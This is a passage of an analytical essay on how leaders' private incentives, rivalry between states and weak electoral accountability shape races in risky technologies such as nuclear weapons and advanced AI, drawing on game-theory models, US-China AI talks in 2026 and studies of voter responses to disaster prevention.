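The threat of removal no longer deters a leader who expects to lose office anyway. George Downs and David Rocke examined this problem in *Conflict, Agency, and Gambling for Resurrection* (1994). Because voters judge a war largely by its result, the prospect of removal after a defeat discourages leaders from starting reckless wars but encourages them to continue a war that is already going badly.

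Suppose that if a leader made peace now, the country would lose 10 units and he would lose office. If he fights on, he has a one-in-five chance of recovering the country's loss and staying in office, and a four-in-five chance of doubling the loss to 20. The country's expected loss from continued fighting is 16, so it would be better off with peace. The leader still prefers to fight, because fighting raises his chance of staying in office from zero to 20 percent.

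A leader might take a similar gamble in a technology race if a rival were about to pull ahead shortly before an election. He could cut safety tests in the hope that a success would keep him in office. If he expects to lose office either way, a disaster in which the country loses 1,500 is no worse for his career than one in which it loses 150. An ordinary bias of 2 no longer leads a government to race once C passes 200, but this leader might race however large C is.

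The argument works best for disasters that leaders survive, such as a lost war or an accident that kills other people. It is weaker for a nuclear war or a loss of control over AI, which could also kill the leader and his family. Ashworth and Ramsay note that the penalties for failure in international crises range from loss of office to death. A leader who expects prison or execution after a defeat has a stronger reason to gamble than one who expects only to lose office.

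### How many supporters a leader needs

In *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003), Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, Alastair Smith, Randolph Siverson and James Morrow argued that leaders' incentives depend on how many people keep them in power. The selectorate is everyone with a say in choosing the leader, and the winning coalition is the part of the selectorate whose support the leader needs.

A dictator who relies on 100 generals and officials can spend $100 million on giving them $1 million each. An elected leader who relies on 20 million voters could give them only $5 each from the same sum, so he gains more support by spending it on things that benefit everyone at once, such as national security. A dictator who loses a war can keep his generals loyal as long as he can still pay them, but an elected leader who loses one has failed to provide the security his supporters wanted. In Jackson and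 Morelli's summary of this result, defeat is relatively worse for democratic leaders, who are generally less prone to war for that reason.

For technology races, the theory could imply the opposite. A country that stays out of a war usually keeps what it had, but one that stays out of a race may fall behind. If voters see that as a defeat, a leader who needs the support of millions of them has a strong reason to race, even without private profit. Bueno de Mesquita and his colleagues also expected democratic leaders to try harder to win the wars they do fight. So a large winning coalition should reduce corrupt reasons for racing more reliably than it reduces racing.

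### How legislators with draft-age sons voted

Few studies can separate a politician's private stakes from his beliefs. *No Kin In The Game* (McGuirk, Hilger and Miller, 2023) does so using votes on conscription in the United States Congress during the twentieth-century wars for which the country drafted soldiers. It compares legislators who had draft-age sons with those who had daughters of the same age.

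The draft applied only to sons. Because a child's sex is close to chance, legislators with draft-age sons should have been similar to those with draft-age daughters in party, ideology and the kind of district they represented. Having a draft-age son made a legislator 7 to 11 percentage points less likely to vote for conscription. Support recovered once the son was too old for the draft, which a lasting difference in beliefs would not easily explain.

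An effect of that size could decide a close vote, though most legislators would have voted the same way with or without a son at risk. The finding also concerns how to raise an army, so it can't show how often private stakes lead a country into war. It is also unclear which group of legislators represented the public better, since many voters had sons too. Legislators with draft-age sons may have cared more than the average voter about the risk to draftees, and those with only daughters may have cared less.

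The study is good evidence that bias exists among elected politicians, but its mechanism doesn't fully apply to nuclear weapons or advanced AI, because a catastrophe would threaten legislators' daughters as well as their sons. Bias in these races would have to come mainly from what leaders stand to gain, such as prestige, power or a later career, or from a belief that the disaster will happen after they have left office.

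### Does holding back lower the risk?

In the race game, each state that races adds its own risk. Suppose instead that the chance of catastrophe is 20 percent whether one state races or both do, perhaps because a single uncontrolled system is enough to cause it.

If the rival races, a state gets −0.2C by racing and −10 − 0.2C by holding back. The loss from catastrophe is the same either way, so the state races however large C is. If the rival holds back, a state gets 10 − 0.2C by racing and 0 by holding back, so restraint is better when C is above 50. At C = 150, two faithful governments could therefore both hold back and get 0, or both race and get −30. In either case, neither could do better by changing its choice alone. Mistrust would then be enough to explain a race that seemed to require biased leaders.

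Recent models of the race to build advanced AI disagree mainly because they assume different things about the rival. Tan's *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2026) assumes that the rival is already racing. In its model, two states compete to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do every kind of human mental work. The first to deploy it pays the cost and takes nearly the whole prize. If the system is unsafe, both states suffer the same disaster.

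The severity of a disaster may not affect whether a state is better off deploying first, because the state that comes second faces the same risk. In an invented example, the prize is worth 30, deployment costs 10, the chance of safety is 80 percent, and a disaster does 100 in harm to each state. The state that deploys first expects 24 from the prize, minus 20 for the risk and 10 for deployment, which comes to −6. The state that comes second expects −20, so going first is better by 14. If the disaster is ten times as bad, the totals become −186 and −200, and the difference is still 14.

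Tan uses the term "suicide region" for the conditions in which states deploy despite an expected loss. A worse disaster makes this region larger, because it makes more deployments harmful without making any of them less attractive than coming second. In nuclear deterrence, by contrast, a state helps to keep the peace by refraining from a first strike, so it has more reason to wait if war would be more destructive.

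Fear of disaster can even speed up the race if each side thinks it is more careful than the other. Suppose a state believes its own system has an 80 percent chance of being safe and its rival's only 70 percent. If a disaster counts as a loss of 1,000, the state's advantage from going first rises from 14 to 114. Tan finds this kind of reasoning in how the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have justified taking part in the race.

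One of Tan's remedies is to share the prize. If the runner-up received 40 percent, the prize would have to be five times as large before either state rushed to deploy. Another remedy is to make the developer liable for unsafe deployment, but no court could collect the penalty after a global catastrophe, and it is hard to see who would enforce it against a great power.

The argument is sound for a state that is sure its rival will deploy immediately if it doesn't. But it leaves out the possibility that both states wait, even though Tan also assumes that more time for research makes AGI safer. The argument may be right about the last moments before deployment, but it is weaker as a claim about governments that still have time to negotiate. Tan draws this contrast with a model by Lisa Abraham, Joshua Kavner and Alvin Moon of the RAND Corporation, which deals with the choice before the race begins.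 In that model, cooperation is stable when the expected harm from AGI going wrong exceeds the advantage of being first.

Roussel and colleagues argue that a moratorium on superintelligence can be in each state's own interest. In their model, a state that races and wins has a 15 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, while one that pauses and still wins causes none. For two evenly matched states in a winner-takes-all contest, with little uncertainty about what it takes to succeed, their formulas imply that a mutual pause is stable if a catastrophe is at least about 1.6 times as bad as a safe victory is good. If it is at least about 8.9 times as bad, a state should pause even while its rival races. Between these thresholds, a state should pause only if it trusts its rival to pause too. If one state is well ahead, it may pause while the other races to catch up.

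Here the risk of catastrophe depends on whether a state races or pauses, because a state that pauses against a racing rival still has roughly an 18 percent chance of winning safely. Pausing lowers the total risk from 15 percent to about 12 percent if the rival races, and from about 12 percent to zero if the rival also pauses.

This makes pausing look rather attractive, because a paused state can still end up with a perfectly safe superintelligence. If a mutual pause meant that neither state got one, and a state that broke the pause were sure to win, the threshold for a stable pause would rise from 1.6 to about 5.7. Roussel and colleagues also treat each country as a single rational actor, which they list as a limitation of the model. A leader with a bias of 2 would pause only if the catastrophe were twice as bad. Two of the seven researchers are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute,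 which campaigns for such a moratorium, though anyone can check the formulas.

### The "Manhattan trap"

Some advocates of racing want the United States to start a superintelligence project modelled on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. They assume that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that states are rational and understand this. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept both assumptions but argue that they imply the race would be disastrous.

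A state that expected to be at the mercy of a rival's superintelligent military would have reason to attack the rival's project before it was finished. A system able to defeat a great power would also be a deadly threat to its own developer if the developer lost control of it. If the developer kept control, the few people in charge could overpower everyone else in their country, and voters could lose the ability to vote their leaders out even though their country had won the race.

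Katzke and Futerman conclude that states face a trust dilemma, in which each prefers to hold back as long as the other does. In their example, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets nothing. (Their printed table gives the 2 to the state that holds back, which contradicts their own definition and looks like a mistake.) With these values, a state should hold back if it sees more than an 11 percent chance that its rival will. Monitoring that is far from perfect could therefore give states enough confidence to hold back.

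Holding back requires more trust in the race game with a shared 20 percent risk. If the size of the catastrophe, C, is 150, a faithful government holds back if it thinks the chance that its rival will also hold back is above one in three. A leader with a bias of 2 needs that chance to be above two in three. If C is 1,500, the faithful government needs a chance of only about 3 percent. The size of the catastrophe therefore matters unless the rival is certain to race. Bias and mistrust also reinforce each other, since a biased leader will reject an agreement that would satisfy the population.

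Katzke and Futerman concede that a state might race despite a threat to humanity. Suppose the United States sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of a superintelligence it builds. It also sees a 20 percent chance that, if it doesn't build one, China will, and the result will be either loss of control or Chinese domination. A government that regards those outcomes as equally bad would build the system. If an agreement lowered the 20 percent risk, the government might decide not to build.

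Voters may not see domination and extinction as equally bad. Katzke and Futerman quote the physicist Arthur Compton, who discussed the possibility that the first atomic test would set fire to the atmosphere. He thought it better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk ending humanity. If voters in the American example agreed with him, they might want restraint, and their government would then be racing against their wishes even though its leaders had nothing to gain personally.

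A state may also reduce the risk by influencing what its rival does. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) consider it unrealistic that an opponent would be certain to race whatever happens, and they take no position on whether a state should race in that case. Racing helps convince the opponent that it must race too, and a state that holds back can still use diplomacy or deterrence.

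They also dispute the usual prisoner's dilemma, in which racing alone is worth 4, mutual restraint 3, a mutual race 2 and holding back alone 0. They lower the value of racing alone to 3, because rivals could steal or sabotage the winning system and it may not bring domination. They lower the mutual race to 1 because of its dangers. Racing is then no better than restraint if the rival holds back, though it is still better if the rival races. In July 2025, they didn't believe that a race to AGI had begun. Their evidence, now more than a year old, was that governments invested little in the most advanced systems and researchers still moved between countries.

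The case for restraint is stronger as long as governments can still influence each other. Tan's result requires near certainty about the rival, and a second racer probably adds risk because it leaves both sides less time for safety work. But an agreement still wouldn't be easy. Katzke and Futerman cite Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who found that arms control is rare because inspections thorough enough to prove compliance can also reveal military secrets. Katzke and Futerman are optimistic because a superintelligence project would need huge data centres that satellites can see. In 2026, however, firms use such data centres both to train their most advanced models and to serve ordinary customers, so satellite pictures can show how much computing power a country has but not how it is used.

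### Talks between the United States and China

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed at the White House in September 2026 to hold talks on AI, which the American side calls "super intelligence". Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the two sides were due to meet by November. Stan (2026) reported in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that they had also agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents.

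Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said on 10 November that the governments planned to alert each other directly to serious incidents, and that he expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) also reports that Trump was reluctant in September to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

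The presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after Washington tightened its rules on Chinese access to advanced chips. They agreed to draw up an action plan for "strategic stability" in their relations generally, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reported that Xi called for closer coordination against AI safety risks and said that AI must always remain under human control. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported an agreement on minimum guardrails, but it did not specify what either side had to do, and the claim needs confirmation from one of the governments.

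None of the measures that Bessent described limits what either country may develop or lets either check what the other is training. They may still make the race less dangerous. Suppose that better testing cuts the risk each racing state adds from 10 percent to 6. At C = 40, both still race, but each population ends up at −4.8 instead of −8. At C = 150, the same improvement leaves both populations worse off. Racing now adds 9 to a state's expected losses and still gains it 10, so two faithful governments that would have held back both race, and their populations end up at −18. Cooperation on safety is therefore a clear gain only if the states would have raced anyway.

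Trump's stated reason for avoiding guardrails is consistent with both rivalry between states and the private stakes of leaders. A faithful president could give this reason if he thought the danger was small, believed China was certain to continue, or expected to win. In the last case, at C = 40, a country that stays ahead even when both race gets 10 − 8 = 2, which is better than being level under an agreement. A president who wanted the prestige of winning, or whose allies profited from the programme, could give the same reason.

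His response to an offer of verified limits would be more informative, particularly if the limits preserved the American lead, because he would then have to explain what the country would still gain by refusing. On 20 November, CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reported that the new chip rules and an unfinished tariff deal were already testing the improved relations. Trump and Xi expected to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami.

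## Why elections discipline leaders poorly over rare, irreversible disasters

Voters can remove a leader who takes too many risks, and a leader who expects this may take fewer. In both cases, voters need evidence to judge the leader by. Bad roads and schools are easy to see, but a small yearly chance of catastrophe may produce nothing visible for decades, whoever is in office.

### The threat of removal in symbols

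In Ferejohn's model, the result a leader achieves is his effort, a, multiplied by θ, the conditions that only he can see, such as how hard a problem is to solve. Voters re-elect him if the result reaches their standard, K. To be re-elected he therefore needs an effort of K/θ, which is larger when conditions are bad and θ is low.

Let φ be what effort costs him, V_in what he can expect from the future if he stays in office, and V_out what he can expect if he loses it. A discount factor δ, between 0 and 1, reduces the weight he gives to the future. He makes the effort if

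φ(K/θ) ≤ δ × (V_in − V_out).

The left side is the effort he would save by shirking, and the right side is what keeping office is worth to him now. Suppose keeping office is worth 6 units of effort and the standard is 3. In good conditions, when θ is 1, re-election takes 3 units of effort, so he does the work. When θ is 0.5, it takes 6, the most he is willing to make. In worse conditions he makes no effort, because falling just short would still lose him the election.

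In a 2023 comment on Ferejohn's paper, Germán Gieczewski and Christopher Li corrected his conclusion that voters should apply the same standard every term. Voters do better if they become more lenient over time, because a leader who expects re-election to get easier will work harder now to stay in office. In one version of the model, the best standards give the leader a 50 percent chance of re-election in the first term and give whoever holds office many terms later a chance of about 68 percent. The standard depends on the date, not on how long a leader has served, so a newcomer who takes office later also faces the easier standard. A leader's effort today therefore depends on how many more years in office they can hope for.

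Voters can discipline leaders by judging results only if the results are a reasonable guide to how leaders acted, the results arrive before the vote, and voters are still alive to act on them. A rare catastrophe can violate all three conditions.

### What four quiet years reveal

Suppose a careful leader runs a 0.5 percent chance of disaster each year and a reckless one runs 1.5 percent. A voter who can't tell which kind is in office starts by giving each a 50 percent chance. Then four years pass without a disaster. The chance of that is 0.995⁴, or 98.0 percent, under a careful leader and 0.985⁴, or 94.1 percent, under a reckless one. The voter should now believe that the leader is careful with a probability of

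0.980 / (0.980 + 0.941) = 51.0 percent.

Voters learn much faster about ordinary failings than about rare disasters. If schools get worse in 60 percent of terms under a negligent leader and 20 percent under a diligent one, a voter who starts out thinking the leader is 50 percent likely to be diligent should raise that to 67 percent after one term in which schools don't get worse, and to 80 percent after a second.

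To be 90 percent sure that a leader is careful about disasters, the voter would need about 218 quiet years. No leader serves that long, so the voter could only learn this about a party or a policy that stayed the same throughout. Yet the reckless policy is much more dangerous, with a 53 percent chance of disaster over 50 years, compared with 22 percent for the careful one. Even after a disaster, there is a 25 percent chance that the leader in office was careful but unlucky.

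The same figures show how little the threat of removal achieves. Let V be the value of another term to the leader, and g what he gains from recklessness, perhaps faster progress or money saved on testing. If voters remove leaders only after a disaster, recklessness lowers his chance of re-election from 98.0 to 94.1 percent. He is careful only if

g ≤ 0.039 × V.

In the schools example, where voters remove a leader when schools get worse, the limit is 0.4 × V, about ten times as high. If overtaking a rival makes a leader popular enough to raise his chance of re-election by four percentage points, the election rewards him for being reckless.

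Voters seem to apply something like the standard K. *Democracy and government performance*, a study of English local elections from 2001 to 2007, found that councils lost support for low performance but gained none for being better than mediocre. A leader who cuts the yearly risk of disaster from 1.5 to 0.5 percent would get no credit from voters like these, because any year without a disaster already seems to meet their standard.

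### What near misses could add

A near miss is an event that would have become a disaster if not for luck or a last safeguard. Near misses happen more often than disasters, so voters could learn more from them. Suppose a near miss occurs in 10 percent of years under a careful leader and 30 percent under a reckless one, independently of any disaster.

| Quiet years | Belief that the leader is careful, from the absence of disasters | Belief if there were no near misses either |
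| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 51.0% | 74.0% |
| 8 | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| 12 | 53.0% | 95.8% |
| 20 | 55.0% | 99.5% |
| 40 | 60.0% | over 99.9% |

A near miss in one of the first four years would lower the belief to 42 percent, and near misses in two of those years would lower it to 16 percent. If voters removed any leader after either a disaster or two years with near misses, a careful leader would stay in office 93 percent of the time and a reckless one 61 percent. The limit on g would rise from 0.039 × V to about 0.32 × V, making the threat of removal roughly eight times as strong.

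Voters can't punish leaders for near misses they don't hear about. Americans who voted in the congressional elections of November 1962 didn't know that a Soviet submarine had almost fired a nuclear torpedo ten days earlier. A leader who stands to lose votes over near misses has a reason to conceal them, and a leader who insists on honest reporting may appear to have more of them. Voters may also disagree about what a near miss means, since some will take it as proof that the safeguards work.

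### Disasters that come after the vote, or leave no voters

Protection against a disaster can take decades to build, as Healy and Malhotra (2009) describe in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*. After Hurricane Betsy struck New Orleans in 1965, the federal government expanded its work on the city's levees and planned to finish by 1978. The completion date slipped to 1991 and then to 2008, and Hurricane Katrina flooded the city in 2005. By then, seven of the eight presidents who had served since Betsy had left office and the eighth could not run again, so voters could no longer vote any of them out.

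A leader who approves a new weapon, or lets a company train a dangerous model, may also have left office before the harm appears. If half of the added risk falls after the next election, the limit on g drops from 0.039 × V to about 0.02 × V. If all of it does, the limit is zero. Caution, meanwhile, has immediate drawbacks, such as higher taxes, a delayed product or a rival who seems to be catching up.

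The threat of being voted out adds no deterrent against a disaster that would kill the voters or end elections. A leader who dies in a nuclear war loses office whatever voters thought of him, so only his wish to live restrains him, and he would have that wish without elections.

Voters also lose their usual way of correcting a mistake. If a governing party mismanages the economy and causes a recession, voters can elect another party and the country can recover. After an irreversible disaster, a new government can't undo the damage, even if voters know exactly which policy was wrong.

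### Why voters might punish a leader who prevents more

Even voters who understand all this may re-elect leaders who do too little. *Preventing Prevention* (Gailmard and Patty, 2019) models policies that cost money at the start and bring benefits over time, such as protection against floods or climate change. Voters in the model are fully rational but don't know politicians' motives. They are certain that incumbents spend less on prevention than would be good for voters, yet they re-elect incumbents at very high rates and would punish one who spent more.

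Voters can reasonably decline to reward spending on disaster prevention if the money attracts dishonest politicians. A leader can use a levee programme to protect a city or to enrich friends in the construction business, and voters may not find out which he did until a flood comes years later.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that 80 percent of politicians are honest, and that honest leaders start a large prevention programme 10 percent of the time and dishonest ones 60 percent of the time. Out of 100 leaders, 8 honest and 12 dishonest ones start a programme, so a leader who starts one has only a 40 percent chance of being honest. Of the 80 who don't, 72 are honest, or 90 percent. An untested challenger has an 80 percent chance of being honest. Voters therefore replace leaders who start programmes and keep leaders who don't, even if they know that honest leaders should start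 more of them. Honest leaders anticipate this, which helps explain why they start so few.

A president who proposed a powerful agency to inspect AI laboratories could face the same suspicion. Voters would have trouble telling whether he wanted to improve safety or to reward friendly firms and punish the others. But a crash programme to beat China would offer at least as many chances to do favours. If voters feared only misuse of public money, they should be wary of the race too.

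### What voters rewarded between 1988 and 2004

Healy and Malhotra compared the results of the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004 in more than 3,000 American counties with federal spending in each county over the three years before each vote. They separated spending on relief, such as payments to farmers who had lost crops, from spending on preparedness, such as flood barriers and training for firefighters. They compared each county with itself at other elections and allowed for national swings, so lasting differences between counties could not explain their findings.

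When disaster relief spending in a county rose from $1 to $10 per person, the president's party gained about 0.77 percentage points of the vote there. Nationally, about $27,000 in relief won one additional vote. Preparedness spending had no detectable effect on votes, and the estimate was close to zero. The federal government spent accordingly, averaging $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness.

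Preparedness was nevertheless a good investment. Healy and Malhotra found that increasing preparedness spending by 1 percent, or $6.7 million, over two election cycles reduced damage in the following cycle by 0.105 percent, or $49.4 million. Each dollar therefore saved $7.37 within four years. Including savings in later cycles, they estimated a total of about $15 per dollar spent, assuming 4 percent interest and a 6 percent annual loss of protection.

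That figure is imprecise, since the statistical uncertainty in the 0.105 percent alone would allow anything from roughly $3 to $27. It is also an average, and governments tend to do the most urgent projects first, so the next dollar would probably save less. But it counts only damage to property and crops, so any lives saved would be an additional benefit. Even at the low end, the spending paid for itself several times over, yet it brought the president no electoral benefit.

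Voters' response to disaster spending depended on who received the money. Relief won votes when the government paid it directly to individuals, but had no clear effect when it went to shared needs such as clearing debris. Voters gave no credit for preparedness projects, even those that began and ended under the same president, who could easily have claimed them as his own. Large projects did no better than small ones. Short memories don't explain this pattern well, because voters rewarded relief about as much when it came early in the term as when it came in the last year.

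It is unclear whether voters would reward preparedness spending if they received it as direct payments, because only 0.4 percent of preparedness money went to individuals. The question hardly arises for nuclear war or a loss of control over AI, since nobody can divide the benefit of avoiding a catastrophe into payments to individuals. A weapons plant or a data centre, however, pays wages in a particular place.

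A disaster can make people value prevention for a while. In late 2006, 30 percent of New Orleans residents named repairs to levees, pumps and floodwalls as one of their top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, only 2 percent of the city's voters called flood protection their top concern. The questions differed, which explains some of the fall but surely not all of it.

### What voters say they would reward

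In *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024) reject the conclusion that voters don't care about prevention. They point out that Healy and Malhotra measured votes but did not ask voters what they wanted. Gilens and his colleagues surveyed 2,932 Americans in 2021 and another 2,104 in 2023, using panels weighted to resemble the country rather than random samples.

In 2021, 69 percent of respondents wanted the government to put disaster prevention before relief, and 20 percent wanted the reverse. Majorities of Trump voters and of people with little trust in government also put prevention first. Before the survey defined prevention, 30 percent of respondents already mentioned it when asked what came to mind about disaster spending, and 33 percent mentioned relief.

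Their views also held up fairly well against opposing arguments. On a scale from 0 to 1, agreement with putting prevention first averaged 0.80 among people who had read only reasons for it and 0.72 among people who had also read reasons for relief. Agreement with putting relief first went from 0.61 to 0.55 in the same test. These views were firmer than American support for the nuclear ban treaty, though nobody in this survey heard the government argue against prevention.

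Participants also judged an imaginary governor running for re-election. In some versions, the governor had raised taxes and cut other programmes to pay for prevention or relief; in others, the governor had refused. Spending more on prevention helped the governor 3.3 times as much as spending more on relief. It also raised the share who would "definitely" vote for the governor by 9.9 percentage points, compared with 1.5 points for relief.

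People don't have to pay a hypothetical tax increase, so Gilens and colleagues also looked at real votes. They found 11 general-election referendums between 1990 and 2022 in which state legislatures asked voters to approve spending on disaster preparedness alone. Voters passed nine of them (82 percent), compared with 75 percent of all referendums of this type. This is reassuring but weak evidence, because one more defeat would have put the pass rate for disaster preparedness slightly below the average.

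Both studies cite one of these measures, in which Californians approved $4.1 billion for flood protection in 2006 with 64 percent of the vote. Gilens and colleagues cite it because a poll two weeks earlier had predicted the result fairly well, which suggests that people mean what they tell pollsters about prevention. Healy and Malhotra cite it because experts had warned about the levees for years, but large-scale action came only after Katrina. Both are probably right, since voters supported the spending once it was on the ballot, but it got there only after a flood in another state.

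### Are voters or politicians at fault?

The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest. The respondents who rewarded the imaginary governor knew how the governor had spent money. Real voters mostly see relief, because reporters cover it after a disaster but rarely cover a flood barrier that works. Gilens and colleagues also cite Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor (2022), who found that state legislators wrongly believed their constituents cared more about relief than prevention. Politicians who believe this have little reason to advertise prevention, so voters hear even less about it.

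The polling is also compatible with much of Gailmard and Patty's model. Voters in that model want more prevention, and would say so in a survey, but they punish the politician who provides it because they suspect his motives. The governor experiment is harder to reconcile with this, because respondents rewarded the extra spending and didn't find the risk of corruption an especially good reason to prefer relief. The election results don't show the predicted punishment either, since preparedness spending had no clear effect in either direction. Such suspicion may decide some cases, but as a general explanation it has less support than the simpler one that voters don't know who spent what.

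Some evidence suggests that politicians could win votes by preparing for disasters. In the late 1990s, the Clinton administration's Project Impact gave 57 communities grants of $500,000 or $1 million to prepare for disasters together with local businesses and leaders. Between 1996 and 2000, the Democratic vote share held up better in participating counties than elsewhere, by 1.9 percentage points. Healy and Malhotra treat this only as a hint, because the chosen counties may have differed in other ways. The Bush administration cancelled the programme in February 2001, on the same day that an earthquake struck near Seattle. The programme was credited with limiting the damage there.

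Georgia Tech's *Americans Want Disaster Prevention, No Matter Their Political Party* (2026) concludes that officials should feel "emboldened". Gilens and colleagues similarly place the problem with institutions rather than voters. Both are right that voters aren't indifferent, but they somewhat understate voters' responsibility. People who approve of prevention when it is described to them, but never ask for it otherwise, give a leader very little reason to provide it. A president choosing between a levee and a relief cheque also has evidence from five real elections in which spending on prevention won no votes.

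### From floods to disasters without precedent

In 95 percent of the cases that Healy and Malhotra studied, at least one natural event, such as a flood or storm, had caused $50,000 or more in damage in the three years before the vote. Researchers can therefore estimate what preparedness saves, and voters have some idea of what happens without it. Nobody can calculate a figure like $15 for AI safety rules, because there is no record of past AI catastrophes to compare. AI experts can't agree on even the first digit of the risk, so the 51 percent example makes elections look more effective than they would be for AI by assuming the voter knows that the two risks are 0.5 and 1.5 percent.

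Governments do invest in some kinds of prevention. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the United States spent heavily on airport security, and Healy and Malhotra suggest that this was because travellers could see it and remembered why it was there. People have no such memory of an unprecedented disaster. A limited AI accident might create one, as Hurricane Katrina did for levees, and that memory would perhaps last about as long.

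The temptation to wait for a disaster and then win votes with relief is one distortion that weakens as disasters get larger. A president can hope to gain votes this way after a flood, but not after a full nuclear war, which would not leave a functioning country behind.

The largest difference between technology races and natural disasters is that a race involves a rival. Building a levee doesn't affect the weather, but slowing down a country's AI companies may affect what China does, and voters know it. Leaders can also present the race itself as prevention, arguing that a new missile prevents an attack or that faster AI development prevents Chinese domination. Gilens and colleagues compare disaster prevention to defence spending, which also protects everyone against an uncertain threat, is hard to monitor and enjoys strong public support. Voters who want to prevent disasters could therefore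 support either restraint or the race, depending on which disaster they fear more.

### People without a vote

A catastrophe would also harm people who can't vote in the country responsible for it. In March 1954, the American hydrogen bomb test Castle Bravo spread fallout over inhabited atolls in the Marshall Islands and over the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. The islanders and the crew could not vote in the U.S. congressional elections that November.

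Better voter control of leaders would not help people in other countries much. In the race game from the previous section, suppose each population would lose 40 in a catastrophe. A country that races alone then gains 6, while its rival's population loses 14. A country that takes no part in the race loses 4, because it bears the added 10 percent risk and gets none of the advantage. A government that served its own voters perfectly would still race, and ten bystander countries would lose a total of 40.

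Future people have even less protection, since no foreign government represents them either. Suppose a catastrophe would mean a loss of 40 for the living population and another 100 for its descendants, and a faithful government holds back only if the loss is above 100. If it counts only those who can vote, the loss is 40 and it races. Counting descendants as well would raise the loss to 140, and it would hold back. Leaving out future people matters most when the catastrophe is extinction. The philosopher Derek Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that killing everyone would be far worse than killing 99 percent of people, because it would also prevent all the lives that could have followed. A voter who considers only people now alive would see a difference of just one percent of the population between the two outcomes.

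Voters can care about others. In Los Angeles County, 67 percent voted for California's flood protection measure in 2006, although most of the money was for levees in the distant Central Valley. Gilens and colleagues also found that views on prevention depended little on whether people had been through a disaster themselves. But the people in the Central Valley were alive, lived in the same state and could vote. Foreigners and future generations depend entirely on how much weight voters choose to give them, so a leader who ignores them loses only the votes of people who object on their behalf.

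## Why a majority view often does not decide elections

A president can ignore what most voters want on an issue and stay in power if few of them choose a candidate because of it. Salience, the weight a voter gives to an issue when choosing a candidate, can matter more than how many people are on each side. The US midterm elections of 3 November 2026 are a useful test because voters chose between candidates who disagreed about AI data centres and many other issues, and in some towns they also voted on data centres alone.

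### What one vote is worth

The economist Anthony Downs argued in *An Economic Theory of Democracy* (1957) that voters have good reason to know little about politics, an idea known as rational ignorance. Learning about a policy takes time, and that effort benefits a voter only if her vote changes the result.

Suppose a voter and 300,000 other people vote in a House of Representatives race, and the Democrat's share of the others' votes is equally likely to fall anywhere between 45 and 55 percent. That leaves about 30,000 possible totals, and her vote would break a tie in only one of them. Suppose also that this seat, out of 435, has a 1 in 100 chance of deciding whether Congress passes an AI safety law. Her vote then has a 1 in 3 million chance of deciding the law. If the law is worth $10,000 to her, that chance is worth a third of a cent, and far less in a safe seat. Ten minutes spent reading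 would take up time worth more to her than that.

The calculation assumes that the voter cares only about herself. If the law is worth $10,000 to each of 340 million Americans, the same small chance is worth more than $1 million to the country, so a public-spirited voter has good reason to study AI policy. She must still work out which candidate would support the law and whether it would do any good. Even after the election, she may never learn whether she chose well.

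Downs expected most people to rely on party labels and on information they get without looking for it. For example, customers get an electricity bill every month whether or not they follow politics. They get no similar information about how likely an AI company is to lose control of its models.

### One vote for many issues

Even a well-informed voter can't express a view on every issue, because she has one vote and each candidate offers a whole programme. The economists Timothy Besley and Stephen Coate argued in *Issue Unbundling via Citizens' Initiatives* (2008) that this bundling can leave policy on particular issues far from what the majority wants.

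In the table below, Adams wants to join a technology race and Baker doesn't. They also disagree about taxes and health care. Five voters each give the three issues equal weight and choose the candidate they agree with on more of them.

| Voter | Agrees on the race with | Agrees on taxes with | Agrees on health care with | Votes for |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Adams | Adams | Baker | Adams |
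| 2 | Adams | Baker | Adams | Adams |
| 3 | Baker | Adams | Adams | Adams |
| 4 | Baker | Baker | Baker | Baker |
| 5 | Baker | Baker | Baker | Baker |
| Majority | Baker, 3–2 | Baker, 3–2 | Baker, 3–2 | Adams, 3–2 |

Adams wins, although on each issue most voters prefer Baker's position. Political scientists call this the Ostrogorski paradox. Adams would also be unwise to adopt the majority's view of the technology race. Voters 1 and 2 would then have no reason to prefer him to Baker, and he would need both their votes to win.

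Bundling has an even stronger effect when the minority cares more about the issue than the majority does. If 100 voters are otherwise evenly split between two candidates, 70 might oppose the technology race and 30 favour it, but only 10 percent of the opponents vote on the issue, compared with 40 percent of the supporters. The candidate who favours the race then gets 12 votes from its supporters, and his rival gets 7 from its opponents. The other 81 voters divide equally, so he wins by 52.5 to 47.5 even though 70 percent of voters oppose the race.

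His advantage disappears once about 17 percent of the opponents vote on the issue, because 17 percent of 70 is about 12. This can happen without anyone changing their mind about the race. A politician who defies a large, indifferent majority is therefore safe only while it stays indifferent, and voters can start to care about an issue much faster than they change their opinion of it.

### Politicians who misjudge their voters

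A politician who wants to follow public opinion can still misjudge it. In *Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion among Political Elites* (2018), David Broockman and Christopher Skovron used surveys from 2012 and 2014 to compare the actual views of American constituencies on nine issues with what 3,765 state-level politicians believed those views to be. Politicians of both parties greatly overestimated support for conservative policies, Republicans most of all. Broockman and Skovron suggested that this may be because Republican citizens had been especially likely to contact their legislators.

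The same conservative bias exists outside the United States. Jean-Benoit Pilet and colleagues found it in 2023 among most of the 866 politicians they interviewed in Belgium, Canada, Germany and Switzerland.

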